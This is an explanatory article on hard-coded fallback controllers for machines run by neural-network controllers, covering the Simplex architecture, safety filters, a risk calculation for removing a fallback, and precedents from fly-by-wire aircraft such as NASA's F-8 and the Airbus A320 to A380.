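# When a hard-coded fallback controller can be removed from a system run by a learned controller

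## What a fallback controller does and what removing it means

A fallback controller is a simple, usually hand-written controller that can take over a machine from the controller that normally runs it. Engineers have built fallbacks into aircraft, cars, spacecraft, robot arms and walking robots. They have done this for decades, but fallbacks matter more now that trained neural networks handle some of the control, because nobody can fully check in advance what a large network will do. A fallback lets the machine operate anyway, because a better-understood controller can take over if the network starts to lead the machine into danger.

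Operators start to consider removing the fallback once the network has run for a long time without mishap. By then the fallback may seem unnecessary, and it costs money, adds parts that can fail, and sometimes takes over when nothing is wrong. They can keep it permanently, remove it once the main controller has a proven record, or remove it because they judge that it does harm. Knowing exactly what the fallback does helps in weighing these options, because people use "removal" to mean at least five different changes.

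### The parts, on a drone

Hegre, Rehberg and colleagues (2025), in *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers*, flew a 1.2 kg quadcopter with a small neural network in place of the usual control software. PX4 is a widely used open-source autopilot. The network takes 15 numbers describing the drone's position error, orientation and motion, and outputs four, one for each motor. The researchers used it for only part of the flight. They took off under PX4's ordinary position controller, switched to the network in mid-air, flew a square, and switched back to land. The ordinary controllers stayed on board throughout, and a pilot could switch back to them at any time.

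In a delivery drone of this kind with no pilot watching, the network is the *primary controller*. The *fallback controller* is a hand-written routine that stops the drone, holds it in a hover and lands it. The *monitor* decides when the fallback takes over. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) calls this arrangement runtime assurance. It keeps a system safe in operation by stepping in when necessary, without first proving the primary safe. Much of its appeal is that engineers verify the monitor and the fallback once, and that job gets no harder when someone swaps in a bigger network. The paper adds that the method should raise confidence in a system, but that engineers still need some confidence in the primary to begin with.

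The monitor has to act before a rule is broken, while the machine is still in the *recoverable set*, the states from which the fallback can keep it safe. In an example from the same tutorial, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything yet, but it is already outside this set because no brakes could stop it in time. For a drone descending at speed *v* at height *z*, a rough version of the set is *v*² ≤ 2*az*, where *a* is the deceleration the fallback can produce. If *a* is 5 metres per second squared, the fastest recoverable descent is 10 metres per second at a height of 10 metres, and 5 metres per second at 2.5 metres.

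This set depends on the fallback as much as on the machine. If the same drone had a gentler fallback that braked at only 2.5 metres per second squared, the speed limit at 10 metres would drop to about 7 metres per second. The monitor would then have to step in earlier, including many times when the network was about to brake by itself.

Engineers commonly find the boundary in one of two ways. The first is to compute a region in advance. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* for a pole balanced on a rotating arm. Their region contains states from which the simple controller is sure to bring the pole back upright. For a wheeled rover, where the dangerous situations are hard to put into equations, they instead used simple limits on speed and on distance to obstacles. The second way is to simulate the fallback while the machine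 runs, as the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) does on the F-16 fighter, where the primary controller is a human pilot. Auto GCAS keeps predicting the path of its own recovery manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a pull-up, and starts the manoeuvre when that path comes too close to the terrain. Regions computed in advance tend to be smaller than necessary, and computing them may be infeasible for complicated machines. Simulation handles complexity better, but small errors grow as the prediction gets longer.

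### The Simplex architecture

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s because factories were afraid to change their control software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant that turned down a proven process improvement because the last attempt to change the control code had stopped production. Simplex let engineers install new software on a running system while trusted software protected the system from faults in the new code. In a demonstration, the team invited audience members to rewrite the program balancing an inverted pendulum and to include bugs, and the trusted software kept the bugs from degrading the control.

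Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with sorting. If you have a slow sorting program that you have proved correct and a fast one that you have not, you can run the fast one, quickly check that its output is in order, and use the slow one if the check fails or time runs out. The result is always correct, however bad the fast program is. Control is harder because there may be no way to tell whether a command is the right one, but it is enough to know that the simple controller can still handle the state the command leads to.

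In the usual statement of the architecture, such as that of Phan, Yang and colleagues, in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, the primary goes by the name "advanced controller" and the fallback by "baseline controller". The monitor hands over control if the machine could leave the safe region within the next update period. Step by step, a simple version works like this:

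1. The primary proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state one step ahead under that command.
3. If that state lies in the recoverable set, the command goes through.
4. If it does not, the fallback's command goes through instead.

The safety argument is by induction. The drone starts in a recoverable state, and each accepted command leads to another recoverable state, so when the monitor rejects a command, the fallback can still recover the drone. The argument doesn't depend on how the primary works, but it assumes that the prediction in step 2 is right. If the real drone departs far enough from its model, for example because of a cracked propeller or an unexpectedly strong gust, the guarantee no longer holds.

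The fallback does not have to do the primary's job. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats this asymmetry as fundamental to Simplex. Our drone's hover-and-land fallback can stay simple because it does not have to deliver parcels. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish recovery controllers, which deal with the emergency and hand control back as soon as they can, from reversionary controllers, which finish the task themselves at lower performance. The Boeing 777's fallback is closer to the second kind. Sha describes the aircraft's normal flight control software as backed by control laws from the older 747, which had been used for more than 25 years, and argues that the aircraft should stay within the range of states those older laws can stabilise.

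The monitor needs a separate rule for returning control to the learned controller. If it returns control as soon as the danger passes, the machine may switch back and forth between the two controllers, which Nesti and colleagues warn can itself make a system unstable. One remedy is to keep the fallback in control until some condition is met. Auto GCAS, for example, holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

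### Safety filters

A Simplex switch uses either the primary's command or the fallback's, whereas a *safety filter* leaves the primary in charge and changes an unsafe command as little as possible. At every step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the command closest to the primary's that keeps the machine recoverable. It minimises ‖*u* − *u*_des‖² subject to a safety constraint, where *u* is the filter's command and *u*_des is the primary's.

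Let *h* measure the margin to the edge of the recoverable set, positive inside the set and zero at the edge. The filter's constraint is usually that the rate of change of *h* must be at least −α*h*, for some positive constant α. The margin may therefore shrink quickly far from the edge, only slowly near it, and not at all once the system reaches it.

For the descending drone, we can use *h* = 2*az* − *v*², with *a* = 5 as before. At a height of 10 metres and a descent of 8 metres per second, *h* is 36. With α set to 1 per second, the constraint requires the drone to brake at 2.75 metres per second squared or more. The filter does nothing if the network already brakes at 3, but if the network does not brake at all, the filter adds 2.75 without changing the drone's sideways motion. A Simplex monitor would not intervene yet, because the speed limit at that height is 10 metres per second, but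 it would take control from the network completely once the drone was about to cross the limit. Such filters tend to act earlier and more gently. A larger α makes the filter wait longer and then brake harder.

A drone with a filter may have no separate controller to remove. Removing its fallback then means removing a constraint on the network's commands. That constraint may have been limiting the commands many times an hour without anyone noticing a "takeover".

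### Learned and engineered controllers

An engineered controller follows rules that a person wrote. PX4's standard software is a chain of such rules, with separate controllers for position, velocity, attitude and rotation rate, and a last stage that divides the effort among the motors. An engineer can say what each stage is for and tune it separately.

A learned controller gets its rule from an optimisation process. Hegre and colleagues wrote a reward function with terms for position error, orientation error, speed, the size of the motor commands and abrupt changes in them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the network in simulation to score well. The resulting network has two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, with about 3,200 adjustable numbers. Although it is small by today's standards, no single number represents a requirement such as "never descend faster than you can stop".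 The rule also reflects the simulated drone it was trained on. On the real quadcopter, the position and velocity tracking largely matched the simulation, but the motor commands varied more, which the researchers attributed to wrong estimates of how fast the motors respond. PX4's *Neural Network Control* now lists two neural modules and marks both as experimental.

A learned controller can also serve as the fallback. *REFLEX* (2026) describes one used only to recover a drone after a collision. It doesn't use estimates of position, velocity, heading or altitude, because a hard impact can corrupt them. Usually, though, the primary controller is learned and the fallback is engineered, and this is the arrangement that makes removal contentious.

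### Five changes that go by the name of removal

Hobbs and colleagues advise against adding runtime assurance to a new design where a simple controller would do the job, where engineers can verify the primary controller exhaustively, or where no failure would matter much. Runtime assurance adds cost, more components that can break and more openings for a cyberattack. For a machine that already has a fallback, "removing" it may mean any of the following.

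The plainest form of removal is deletion, which takes the code or hardware out of the design so that it can't be used again without a rebuild. One reason to do this on small machines is limited memory. PX4's *Neural Networks* says that the neural module takes up roughly 50 kilobytes and that many flight controller boards are nearly full, so builders may have to drop other modules to fit it. It suggests dropping those for other vehicle types, such as rovers and fixed-wing aircraft. On a board with less space, the controllers that the network has replaced would be obvious ones to drop next.

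Another option is to leave the fallback on board but disable it whenever the primary is active. PX4 comes close to this, though the pilot can still choose another mode. *Neural Network Module* explains how a custom flight mode can turn off the standard modules it replaces. The example network, which replaces everything, turns off the stage that allocates effort to the motors. Without the pilot and the automatic takeover, the fallback could not act while the network was flying.

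Suspension switches the fallback off only for a phase or a task, then back on. Auto GCAS must not start a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre. PX4 has an optional setting that lets custom flight modes defer the autopilot's failsafes (its automatic emergency responses), but the example network does not use it.

Engineers can also keep the fallback running but limit its authority. F-16 pilots can select a "min" mode, which shrinks Auto GCAS's safety buffers for low-level flying but gives less protection. The equivalent for a filter would be a cap on how far it may alter a command. In 1995, Sha and colleagues expected something similar. A new component would start out under built-in checks and detailed monitoring, and engineers would reduce some of those measures as its risk fell. Their report gives no test for when the risk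 has fallen far enough.

Last, a designer may replace one backup with another. The original Simplex procedure for an upgrade runs the new unit alongside the old one, monitoring its output without using it, and switches over once the new unit settles. The old unit can then be removed, and the guard can stay. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers*, by Mehmood, Bak and colleagues, replaces the verified guard with a backup that may be unverified, even a neural network. At each step, the backup proposes a full sequence of commands that starts with the primary's next command and ends somewhere safe. A decision module checks the sequence and stores it if it passes. If the next proposal fails the check, the machine follows the stored sequence. In simulation, this kept 15 aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart as they crossed the centre of a circle, with a backup built on a neural network known to be unsafe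 by itself. The decision module, rather than the backup, must then be proven correct, and it becomes more complex and has to be fast.

An argument for one of these changes often doesn't support another. For example, good reasons for silencing a ground-avoidance system on final approach don't justify deleting it.

### When removal lowers risk

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows what the disagreement is about. It treats all accidents as equally bad and all rates as constant, and it ignores undelivered parcels and everything else that is not an accident. It needs five quantities.

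- *d* is the rate of true demands, situations that would end in an accident if the fallback did not take over.
- *q* is the chance that the fallback fails on a true demand. It has to cover the whole chain, including a monitor that misses the danger.
- *s* is the rate of needless takeovers, when the primary would have coped.
- *h* is the chance that a needless takeover causes an accident.
- *r* is the accident rate of the primary alone, with the fallback gone.

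With the fallback in place, accidents come from true demands that it fails to handle and from needless takeovers that go wrong, at a combined rate of *dq* + *sh*. Without it the rate is *r*. So removal lowers risk only if

*r* < *dq* + *sh*.

If the primary behaves the same way with or without the fallback, every true demand becomes an accident once the fallback is removed, so *r* = *d*. A primary that learned with a fallback in place may have come to rely on it, in which case *r* = *kd* with *k* greater than 1.

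Suppose true demands arise once in 100,000 hours (*d* = 10⁻⁵ per hour), the fallback fails one time in a hundred (*q* = 0.01), needless takeovers happen once in a thousand hours (*s* = 10⁻³ per hour), and one in ten thousand of those causes an accident (*h* = 10⁻⁴). The two terms are then equal, at 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour each. The drone has 2 × 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour with the fallback and 10⁻⁵ without it, so removing the fallback makes accidents fifty times as frequent.

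Now let the primary improve while the fallback stays as it is:

| True demands per hour (*d*) | Accidents per hour with the fallback | Without it, *k* = 1 | Without it, *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁸ | 1.001 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ |

The second column barely changes after the first two rows, because needless takeovers keep causing accidents however good the primary becomes. The break-even point is therefore *d* = *sh*/(*k* − *q*), which is about 10⁻⁷, or one true demand in ten million hours, when *k* = 1, and about 10⁻⁸ when *k* = 10. In this example the primary has to get a hundred times better before removal reduces accidents, or a thousand times better if it relies on the fallback as much as *k* = 10 implies.

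Of the other quantities, the fallback's failure rate matters less than how often its needless takeovers cause accidents. At the starting value of *d*, with *k* = 1, the fallback could fail on 98 of every 100 true demands and still lower the risk slightly. Frequent failure is therefore a weak reason by itself to remove the fallback, though a good reason to repair it. But if one needless takeover in a hundred caused an accident, instead of one in ten thousand, the fallback would do slightly more harm than good. A drone that makes an emergency landing over a motorway might come close to that rate, while one that hovers over a field would not.

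The same sum covers the milder changes, with different inputs. For a suspension, every quantity has to be the value for the phase in which the fallback is suspended. An aircraft on final approach is flying towards the ground on purpose, so *s* would be very high there, and a sudden pull-up could be dangerous. Cutting the fallback's authority will usually lower *s* and raise *q*. For a replacement, *r* drops out, and we compare *dq* + *sh* for the old fallback and the new one.

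Operators cannot observe *r* while the fallback is on. They can count accidents and takeovers, but in this example about 100 of every 101 takeovers are needless. To identify the one that was needed, they have to determine what the network would have done if it had kept control, which the takeover prevented them from seeing. Replaying the event in simulation gives an estimate, but its accuracy depends on the simulator. Even a perfect count of *d* would leave *k* unknown.

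A clean accident record also doesn't show that the fallback can be removed. With the starting numbers, a fleet with its fallback has about an 82 per cent chance of flying a million hours without an accident, while the same fleet without it would average ten accidents over those hours.

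## The case for keeping the fallback for good

The argument for a permanent fallback rests on the Simplex safety proof, not on the accident record. The proof holds whether the network is excellent, untrained or full of bugs.

In the earlier inequality, *q* is the chance that the fallback fails on a true demand. A sound proof makes *q* zero for the hazards the proof covers, and engineers can establish this without knowing how often true demands arise. An operator who removes the fallback has to show instead that *r*, the accident rate of the primary alone, is very low, which is much harder when the primary is a large network.

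Retraining strengthens the case for keeping the fallback, because each new version of a network is in effect a new controller with no track record. With a checked fallback in place, the operator can install a new version as soon as training ends, since a bad update reduces performance but leaves the safety proof intact. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) presents a method that needs an accurate model only of the recovery mode. The method does not filter the primary controller's behaviour, and its guarantee holds as long as a certified switch to the recovery mode remains possible. On this view, removing the fallback also removes the guarantee, because no one has proved anything about the learned controller that remains.

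### When the fallback has to take over

The monitor needs little information about the primary, as the example of a car shows. The car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and the monitor makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. Between decisions the primary may do anything the car is capable of, at worst accelerating at 2 metres per second squared. The fallback brakes at 6 metres per second squared.

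At each decision, the monitor must check whether the fallback could still stop the car if the primary kept control for one more interval and issued the worst possible commands.

1. The car's speed at the end of the interval would be 20 + 2 × 0.1 = 20.2 metres per second.
2. During the interval it would cover 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.01 metres.
3. To stop from 20.2 metres per second, the fallback needs 20.2² / (2 × 6) = 34.00 metres.
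4. The total is 2.01 + 34.00 = 36.01 metres.

The primary gets another tenth of a second only if the obstacle is at least 36.01 metres away. At the first decision with a smaller gap, the fallback brakes. It will succeed, because the gap was large enough one decision earlier, the car has covered at most 2.01 metres since then, and the remaining 34 metres are what the brakes need. For speed *v*, decision interval *τ*, worst acceleration *a* and braking *b*, the switching distance is

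*vτ* + ½*aτ*² + (*v* + *aτ*)² / 2*b*.

A monitor that decided only every half second would have to step in at 47 metres. The only property of the primary in the formula is its worst acceleration, which depends on the car. "Whatever the primary does" therefore means anything it can do within the car's acceleration limit, and if an update raised that limit, someone would have to redo the calculation.

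*Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (Nigam and Talcott, 2023) separates the two properties that engineers must prove under such a rule and shows how to generate both proofs automatically. The monitor must sample often enough, and the fallback must return the system to lower risk within a bounded time.

Researchers at NASA have gone further and had a theorem prover check the switching logic itself. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, treat a drone's primary as a black box and reduce the safety of the whole arrangement to three smaller proofs:

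- The drone starts safe, and either the monitor's condition holds or the fallback can already cope.
- However the primary flies between two checks, the drone stays safe, and if the monitor's condition has failed by the next check, the fallback can still cope.
- From any state with which the fallback can cope, it keeps the drone safe for as long as it runs.

If the fallback is to hand control back, engineers must also prove that the monitor's condition holds whenever the hand-back rule allows a return.

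In one of their examples, two drones approach each other head-on between tall buildings. The fallback moves one of them sideways while it keeps flying forward. If *D* is the required separation, *V* the top speed of each drone, *A* the sideways acceleration and *τ* the time between checks, the primary may keep control only while the gap exceeds *D* + 2*V*(*τ* + √(2*D*/*A*)). The square root is the time the drone needs to move sideways by *D*. With a required separation of 10 metres, top speeds of 15 metres per second and a sideways acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the limit is 73 metres at ten checks a second and 100 metres at one check a second.

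The proofs also revealed design requirements. To prove that one drone could safely follow another, the team had to add an upper limit on the time between checks. For a fixed-wing aircraft confined to a circular airspace, they needed a warning zone around the edge as wide as two turning radii plus the distance flown between checks. All three examples are proofs about equations of motion and assume known limits on speed.

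### Answering the charge of excessive caution

The switching rule does not account for what the primary controller is about to do, so it can cause unnecessary stops. If the network would start steering around a parked van at a distance of 30 metres, the fallback still makes an emergency stop at 36. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that frequent unnecessary stopping does not resolve the trade-off between safety and usefulness, and recommends reporting false alarms and task success alongside successful recoveries. Most recent work on Simplex aims to lower *s*, the rate of needless takeovers, without giving up the guarantee.

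**Neural Simplex.** In the original Simplex, once the fallback took over, the primary controller stayed off until someone switched it back on. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) use the takeover to retrain the primary controller, a neural network. While the fallback is in control, the network keeps outputting commands, which the machine does not carry out. A simulator predicts where each command would have led one step later. A command that would have taken the machine out of the recoverable set receives a large penalty, and any other command receives a score for performance. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the network at every step.

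The network gets control back when a simulation of the next several steps shows no new takeover or, under a simpler rule, when the machine is well clear of the switching boundary. The team used the simpler rule for a small simulated rover. At the rover's top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the fallback takes over if the next step would bring the nearest obstacle within 0.41 metres, and to prevent rapid switching, it returns control only at 0.81 metres or more.

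The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 simulated runs, which produced about 71,000 updates. The researchers then ran the network without any fallback from 1,000 starting points. After the retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable command in 8 runs, down from 100, and reached its target in 970, up from 865. Another three million steps of ordinary training helped less than these updates, probably because the retraining concentrated on situations the rover actually met.

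These results assume that both controllers can see the machine's full state and that the one-step simulation is accurate. The rover's obstacles also stayed in the same places for training and testing. Still, the results support the case for a permanent fallback well. Few operators would let a network update itself in the field without a fallback, and eight failures in 1,000 runs is far too many for a machine that could hurt someone.

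**Black-Box Simplex.** The fallback itself is another reason for caution, because engineers can usually prove only a simple one safe in advance, and a simple one may have a small recoverable set. The replacement scheme described earlier, in which a decision module checks each proposed command sequence and stores the last one that passed, avoids the need for that proof. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove two theorems about this scheme in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. The first is that if the machine starts with a safe stored sequence and the module accepts only safe ones, the machine always has a safe sequence to follow, however bad both controllers are. A module that rejected everything would also meet this guarantee, so the second theorem gives conditions under which the primary keeps control at every step: its commands are always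 recoverable, the backup finds a safe continuation whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe sequence.

In simulations of F-16s flying towards a common centre, the researchers compared Black-Box Simplex with neural networks for collision avoidance acting alone. The aircraft had to stay at least 1,500 feet apart. With three aircraft, the networks let two of them pass within 175 feet of each other, while Black-Box Simplex kept them 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, both methods were safe, but the networks forced detours that left 5,342 feet between the closest pair. Black-Box Simplex left 1,600 feet and let the aircraft fly much nearer to their intended paths, so a verified check can be less intrusive than an unverified one.

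The module needs an accurate model of the machine and enough computing power to finish its check before the next decision. For seven simulated robots with uncertain positions or disturbances, the check took about two milliseconds. On a laptop, the F-16 model ran 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, with a decision every two seconds. At that speed, one laptop simulating 15 aircraft in turn could look only about seven seconds ahead between decisions. If a check runs out of time, the aircraft stay safe by following the stored sequence, but this overrides the primary unnecessarily.

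An option that needs less computing at run time is to do most of it in advance and adjust the result to the circumstances. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a system that prepares a recovery profile of each fallback during design, then uses it to build the recoverable set for current conditions while the machine runs. In the paper's test, the system kept sideways deviation below a 1-metre limit with an average of one brief intervention per run. The computation usually took about 0.03 milliseconds of a 50-millisecond control period, and at most 4.13 milliseconds.

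A learned controller that is failing can sometimes recover if nothing overrides it. *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, 2026) studies this on a simulated spacecraft. Its learned controller infers faults in the actuators, the devices that turn or push the craft, and adapts to them in flight. Within the range of faults it had trained on, it recovered from 97.8 per cent of those that reversed an actuator's direction and 94.4 per cent of those that changed its strength. A conventional controller with no information about the faults recovered from none. But adapting takes time, and a shield that switches to a safe hold and stays there can interrupt the learned controller before it finishes.

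Shojaei's remedy is to set a deadline for recovery using split conformal prediction, a statistical method. For example, engineers might run the controller on 99 simulated faults, record how long each recovery takes (counting a failure as infinitely long), and take the 90th shortest time as the deadline. If the next fault comes from the same distribution, the controller has at least a 90 per cent chance of recovering by the deadline. The shield takes over only if the craft is still in trouble at that point. In the experiments, this kept the controller 94.5 per cent autonomous while still catching failures to recover.

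This kind of deadline gives a weaker assurance than the switching distance for the car. It limits the shield's interruptions to about one fault in ten in the example, but does not show that the spacecraft can survive the wait. The design also needs a hard limit at which the shield takes over regardless of the forecast, while there is still time for the safe hold to work. The forecast is also less reliable when new faults differ from old ones. Even a retrained version of the controller recovered from only 57 to 67 per cent of faults outside the range of its training.

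### NVIDIA's two driving stacks

DRIVE AV, the driving software NVIDIA supplies for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, already uses a related design on the road. An end-to-end AI model does the core driving, and a classical safety stack runs in parallel. The end-to-end model is a single network that turns sensor data into a planned path, while the classical stack has separate modules for perception, prediction and planning. Marco Pavone, a researcher at NVIDIA, says the extra safeguards are there because end-to-end systems rule out the traditional practice of designing and verifying a system piece by piece.

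In a diagram in NVIDIA's product brief for its Halos safety system (2025), the car's controls receive either a validated plan from the end-to-end model or a "fallback plan" from the modular stack. At an industry conference in September 2026, NVIDIA's Matt Cragun described an arbitration layer that evaluates the trajectories from both stacks in real time and selects one, according to 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026). At the same event, a PwC consultant called such hybrids of rules and end-to-end AI the mainstream of development. Uber, by contrast, disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking in its test cars while Uber's software drove.

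This is the company's account of how the system works. NVIDIA's Sarah Tariq has also said that the system usually chooses the AI's path, as reported in RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026). That would be good news if the AI's path is usually the better one, but it could also happen because the arbitration layer's criteria are too lenient.

According to the brief, the inspection company TÜV SÜD certified NVIDIA's development process and its DriveOS 6.0 operating system to the strictest level of the main automotive safety standard. TÜV Rheinland assessed DRIVE AV against United Nations safety requirements for complex electronic systems. The CLA earned five stars from Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, partly for its active safety features. These checks have value, but the brief doesn't give a rate for the most important failure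 here, in which the arbitration layer passes a dangerous trajectory when the classical stack had a safe one.

The design also differs from Simplex in ways that make it weaker evidence for the guarantee. According to RoboHorizon, the car chooses the "safest and most comfortable path" of the two. Comparing two plans does not show that a verified fallback could still bring the car to safety, since both plans may be bad.

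The CLA is also a level 2 car, so a human driver has to supervise it and is the last fallback. According to NVIDIA's safety report, failures at level 2 return control to the driver, while at levels 3 and 4 the system must itself reach a "minimal-risk condition", such as a safe stop. The CLA shows that a manufacturer found it practical to keep a classical stack beside a capable learned one, but not how well the pair would work without a driver.

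### What the guarantee leaves out

Simplex proofs cover only the unsafe states that someone specified. Phan and colleagues' other main example is an artificial pancreas for people with type 1 diabetes. Its fallback switches off the insulin pump, because no controller can take back a dose already given. Blood glucose should stay between 4 and 11 millimoles per litre, but only the lower limit defines the recoverable set. The fallback can therefore work exactly as proved while the patient's glucose climbs past 11. Similarly, the aircraft in the F-16 simulations start with a stored sequence in which they circle forever, which is permanently safe only because the model does not include fuel.

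A wrong model of the machine can be just as serious. Suppose the road is wet and the car's brakes deliver 4 metres per second squared, but the monitor assumes 6. The monitor still intervenes at 36 metres, but the fallback now needs about 53 metres to stop the car. In the worst case the car hits the obstacle at nearly 12 metres per second, or 42 km/h. Engineers can assume 4 instead, but then the fallback will also intervene at 53 metres on dry roads, where 36 would be enough, so a safer margin causes more needless takeovers.

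Sensor errors cause the same kind of trouble. If the monitor reads the distance as two metres longer than it is, the car may hit the obstacle at about 5 metres per second, even on a dry road. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) says that when a spacecraft approaches another object, the clearance has to cover errors in estimated position, movement during sensing and computation, tracking error and braking distance. It adds that a navigation system's own estimate of its uncertainty does not supply the limit on disturbances that a proof requires. If the estimated error is half a metre, for example, the actual error could still reach two metres.

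If the sensors miss the obstacle, the monitor has no distance to put into the formula. A camera problem that hides the obstacle from the primary controller may also hide it from the monitor. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) addresses this by extending the architecture beyond control commands to perception, where a safety component and a machine-learning component can work together to detect hazards. The designers then have to justify their assumptions about what the safety component can detect.

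None of these failures is a good argument for removing the fallback. On the wet road, the fallback still slows the car from 20 metres per second to 12, and a primary that never saw the obstacle would not have slowed it at all. But the failures do mean that the operator cannot assume *q* is zero. The operator has to estimate it for real roads and real sensors, and count the needless takeovers too. Keeping the fallback permanently can easily be the better choice, especially for a machine that can stop safely almost anywhere. For an aircraft that cannot stop, or a car in fast traffic, the result depends much more on what happens after the fallback takes over.

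## The case for removal on a proven record, from aircraft and reactors

Aviation engineers have gone furthest in removing backups that their predecessors relied on, even though an aircraft cannot stop safely in mid-air. Pilots once moved an airliner's control surfaces through rods, cables and pulleys. Concorde, the first airliner with electrical flight controls, kept those parts as a backup, but the Airbus A380 has none of them.

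Supporters of removal on a proven record see dropping a backup as a normal part of engineering. They argue that engineers need a backup while they are still finding the faults in a new system, and can remove it after enough good service. They compare a neural network that flies a drone today to the flight computers of the 1970s, and argue that making it keep a hand-written fallback forever would be like making the A380 carry mechanical control cables.

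Aircraft provide only a limited precedent for removing a fallback, because the engineers who took out the control cables put in other backups, and later faults showed why the aircraft needed them.

### NASA's F-8

Fly-by-wire control sends the pilot's commands to the control surfaces as electrical signals, usually through a computer. Deets, in *Design and Development Experience with a Digital Fly-by-Wire Control System*, names a lack of experience in designing highly reliable systems as a major deterrent to using such controls on transport aircraft. To gain some of that experience, NASA replaced the mechanical flight controls of an F-8C fighter in 1972 with a digital computer of the type used on the Apollo lunar lander, and added a three-channel analogue computer as a backup. The backup ran no software, so a bug in the digital computer's program could not recur in it.

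NASA therefore removed the cables before the digital system had any flight record. It relied instead on ground testing and a test site with room for an emergency landing. According to Tomayko's *Computers Take Flight* (2000), the pilot, Gary Krier, had spent more than 200 hours in a simulator that used the same kind of hardware and software as the aircraft. He had also practised in an unmodified F-8 until he was sure he could reach a dry lakebed with only engine power and the rudder. For the first take-off, the team chose the runway direction with miles of empty lakebed beyond it, because nobody wanted to try the backup for the first time close to the ground.

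A NASA fact sheet records that the pilots never needed the backup in flight during this first phase. That record doesn't count a close call on about the twentieth flight, when the backup took over at landing. Three seconds before touchdown, in a 35-knot wind, the primary system dropped into its simplest mode. Krier had to move the stick so much that hydraulic pressure fell, and the aircraft switched to the backup as the wheels touched the runway. The ground crew had noticed the backup drifting in roll before take-off but had let him take off anyway.

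The team also used the backup on purpose. In the autumn of 1973, they tested a side-stick for the future F-16 and connected it only to the analogue backup computer. Six test flights therefore used the backup, some of them during take-off and landing.

For the second phase, which first flew in 1976, NASA installed three identical IBM computers and a new backup. IBM had predicted that each computer would fail about once every 5,500 hours, but by the middle of 1975 each was failing about once every 204 hours. Tomayko traces many of the failures to one manufacturing fault. The makers of the circuit boards had thinned a coating fluid, which seeped between the layers and expanded when the computer warmed up. In September 1976, just after the first flight, the interval between failures was still only 375 hours, and it never reached IBM's forecast.

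Three unreliable computers can make a reliable system if they fail independently. If each fails once in 375 hours on average, the chance that all three fail during a one-hour flight is (1/375)³, or about 2 × 10⁻⁸. But if one failure in a hundred has a shared cause that stops all three, the chance is at least 1/37,500, about 1,400 times higher. Engineers call these common-cause failures. A fourth identical computer would hardly help against them, so the usual defence is a *dissimilar backup*, built differently enough that one fault is unlikely to disable both systems.

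### From Concorde to the A380

Airliner manufacturers moved more slowly than NASA and gave up the mechanical controls a piece at a time.

| Aircraft | Mechanical link newly removed | Last backup |
|---|---|---|
| Concorde (first flight 1969) | None | Mechanical, on all three axes |
| A320 (in service 1988) | To the ailerons, spoilers and elevators | Mechanical, to the rudder and the adjustable tailplane |
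| A340-600 (2002) | To the rudder | Electrical to the rudder, mechanical to the tailplane |
| A380 | To the tailplane | Electrical, to the rudder, elevators and ailerons, with tailplane trim |

Concorde's analogue electronics commanded every control surface. Digital control of airliners began in the early 1980s on aircraft such as the A310, but only for slats, flaps and spoilers, where losing the function would merely give the crew more work. Pascal Traverse, who worked on Airbus's flight controls, describes the A320 as a careful disruption in *(Careful) Disruption for Safety* (2026). He points to its proven architecture and to early trials with pilots, on Concorde in 1978 and on an A300 in 1983 and 1985.

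Airbus could drop most of the A320's mechanical links because the aircraft was flyable without them. *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft* (Briere, Favre and Traverse, 2001) explains that an airliner's rudder also makes it roll, so a pilot can use it to turn without ailerons. For pitch, the pilot can adjust the whole tailplane with a trim wheel. This works only if the aircraft is stable by itself. The designers could have reduced drag somewhat by making the A320 less stable, but they judged that there was little to gain beyond a certain point, and stopped where a pilot could still fly on the mechanical backup. The B-2 bomber and the F-22 fighter are naturally unstable, so mechanical links alone would be little use to their pilots.

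Five computers replaced the mechanical links that were removed, and any one of the five can fly the aircraft safely. Two are elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) and three are spoiler and elevator computers (SECs). Different teams designed and built the two types, using different microprocessors and functional specifications. Each computer has a command channel and a monitoring channel that run different software, and it shuts itself off if the two disagree by too much. The system therefore runs four software packages, although one would be enough to do the job.

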